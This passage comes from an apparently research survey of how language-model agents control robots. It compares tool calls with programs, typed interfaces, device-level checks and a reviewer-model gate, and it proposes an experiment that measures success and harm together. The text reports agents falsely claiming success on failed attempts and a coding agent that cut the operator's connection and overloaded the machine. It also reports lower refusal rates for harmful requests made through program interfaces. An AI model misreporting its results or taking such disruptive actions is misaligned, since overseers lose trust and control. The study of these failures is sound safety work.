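An agent also has to notice a failure before it can try again. Opus 5 with the researchers' harness claimed success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts, and Astra in three of 20. A class that checks the result itself, for example by measuring whether the gripper still holds something, would make retries depend less on the model's judgement. The study used one fixed scene for each task and no real robot, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

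### One call at a time or a whole program

Designers can also narrow an interface by banning programs and letting the model make only one tool call at a time. In CodeAct (2024), an early comparison of the two approaches on digital tasks, models that wrote their actions in Python had success rates up to 20% higher than models that wrote them as JSON or text.

Results for robots are more mixed. ALRM (2026) tested ten language models on writing programs and nine of them on making tool calls as well. According to Li and colleagues, most large models scored higher with tool calls, although these usually took longer. GPT-5 and models with up to eight billion parameters did better with programs. But no robot moved in these tests, even in simulation. The functions returned placeholder positions, and other language models compared the planned actions with a reference answer. ALRM therefore shows only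 how well the models planned, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.

Three other studies in the survey measured whether the tasks succeeded.

| Study | One call at a time | Programs | Could the model revise its program during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URAI | 56% | 24% | No |
| PyRUA-Lean | 63.1% | 71.7% | Yes |
| SO-101 Bench | 35% | 67% | Yes |

In URAI, the model wrote its whole program in advance, so it couldn't react to an unexpected result unless it had already written code for that case. Programs did better in the two studies that let the model write more code after seeing results. Another study, VLCP, isolated this effect by comparing only programs. Success across 57 simulated tasks rose from 3.5% to 35.1% when the model could rewrite its code during the task. Being able to respond to results seems to matter more than the choice between calls and code.

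The evidence for programs still has weaknesses. PyRUA-Lean ran each of its 700 task instances once. SO-101 Bench used GPT-6.1 Sol in both conditions but with different harnesses, which could explain some of the gap. On the PyRUA-Lean instances that both agents solved, programs cost about $0.74 per episode, compared with $1.63 for tool calls.

SO-101 Bench also tested an agent in which the model wrote a program but left each grasp to a neural network trained to control the arm from camera images. This agent succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 40 when the model's program did everything and 32 when the network worked alone. A controlled class can offer such a network as one of its methods.

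Preventing a model from writing programs doesn't always reduce what it can do. In Show-Harness, the model writes no code. It chooses small movements and gripper commands one at a time, and ordinary software converts them into bounded motions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this succeeded in 89% of 100 trials on a real robot. But all ten tasks involved putting an object into a container, so a few simple movements were enough. The same interface would be a poor way to control a telescope, which needs timing and arithmetic more than constant decisions from a model.

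### Whether types and device checks remove the cost

Zhou and colleagues claim that their typed language allows expressive programs while keeping strong control. Their reference-compiling agent could get the same protection from a single tool that fetches an entry from the database and writes it directly to the file. But the model couldn't run code on the results, so it would have to read them itself to find the earliest of 50 papers. In the typed version, it can sort and filter them with any calculation.

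The type check rejects some useful changes. If the database misspells an author's name, the agent can't correct it, because only the library can create a trusted reference. The agent can't relax the rule either, so a programmer has to add a new function or a new trusted source. Stricter policies reduce capability more, as the tests with hijacked subagents showed.

Checks at the device avoid this work for each new program but require other work. The trapped-ion filter, for example, needs an accurate simulator, and it still excludes programs that choose the next pulse based on a measurement made during the same run.

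| Boundary | What it still forbids | Who pays for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled class | Any action without a method | Programmers who add and test methods |
| Typed language | Values and effects that the types don't permit | Programmers who write the types and declare trusted sources |
| Simulation before each run | Programs that the simulator can't follow | People who build the simulator, and operators who approve exceptions |
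| Limits during the run | Commands outside the limits, even harmless ones | Specialists who set the limits for each device |

Device-level checks needn't lower success on useful tasks. LEASH, which Li and colleagues also describe, uses a separate model to review a robot's task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pour. On 92 simulated tasks, LEASH cut GPT-6 Astra's harm rate from 11.23% to zero and GPT-6 Luna's from 61.23% to 12.68%. All four models tested also completed more tasks safely. These gains depend on the reviewing model detecting danger, and each review adds time and expense.

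Auriga shows that programs can be valuable behind such a gate. Its software previews each movement and stops the robot if it strays too far from the plan. GPT-6 Astra solved all 30 selected cases when it could write Python, but only 19 when it was limited to direct tool calls. The comparison did not include a version without the gate, so the results don't show how much the gate reduced capability.

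### An experiment that measures success and harm together

A wide interface may let a model complete more tasks but also do more damage, so success rates alone can't show which interface is best. During a preliminary run of RHO, a system for developing robot programs, a coding agent with shell access closed the operator's connection and then started so many processes that it overloaded the computer.

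The interface can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Li and colleagues report that seven recent models, tested in simulation, refused 73% of harmful requests when users made them in text. The rate fell to 25% when the models wrote robot programs, and to 18–19% when they set gripper positions or joint angles directly. These figures don't show how well the same models did ordinary work through each interface, or how many harmful actions a device-level check would have stopped.

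A better experiment would use one simulated arm with four interfaces: high-level functions only, low-level functions only, both together, and raw access to the driver. Testing both together would separate the benefit of extra help from the harm from removing options. Running each interface with and without the same device limits, and with a weak and a strong model, would give 16 conditions. Every agent would get the same number of model calls.

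Expert programmers would try the tasks first. The set should include some tasks that they can complete with high-level functions and some that they can't, so that researchers can tell an impossible task from a difficult one. A separate monitor would record every collision, excessive force and movement out of bounds, including those the agent caused during successful attempts. It would also record blocked commands, because a model that keeps attempting dangerous movements depends heavily on the limits.

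Detecting a difference in harm requires much larger samples than detecting a difference in success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% success at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 trials per condition. To distinguish harm in 1% of trials from harm in 2%, they would need about 2,300 per condition, or 36,800 for all 16 conditions. Those trials would cost about $27,000 at PyRUA-Lean's $0.74 per episode, or nearly $1 million at the $27.10 per attempt that GPT-6 Astra cost in Embodied First Exam, another simulated benchmark. Researchers could begin by comparing high-level functions only with low-level functions only, using the strong model with the device limits switched on. Those two conditions would need about 4,600 trials and cost about $125,000 at the higher price.
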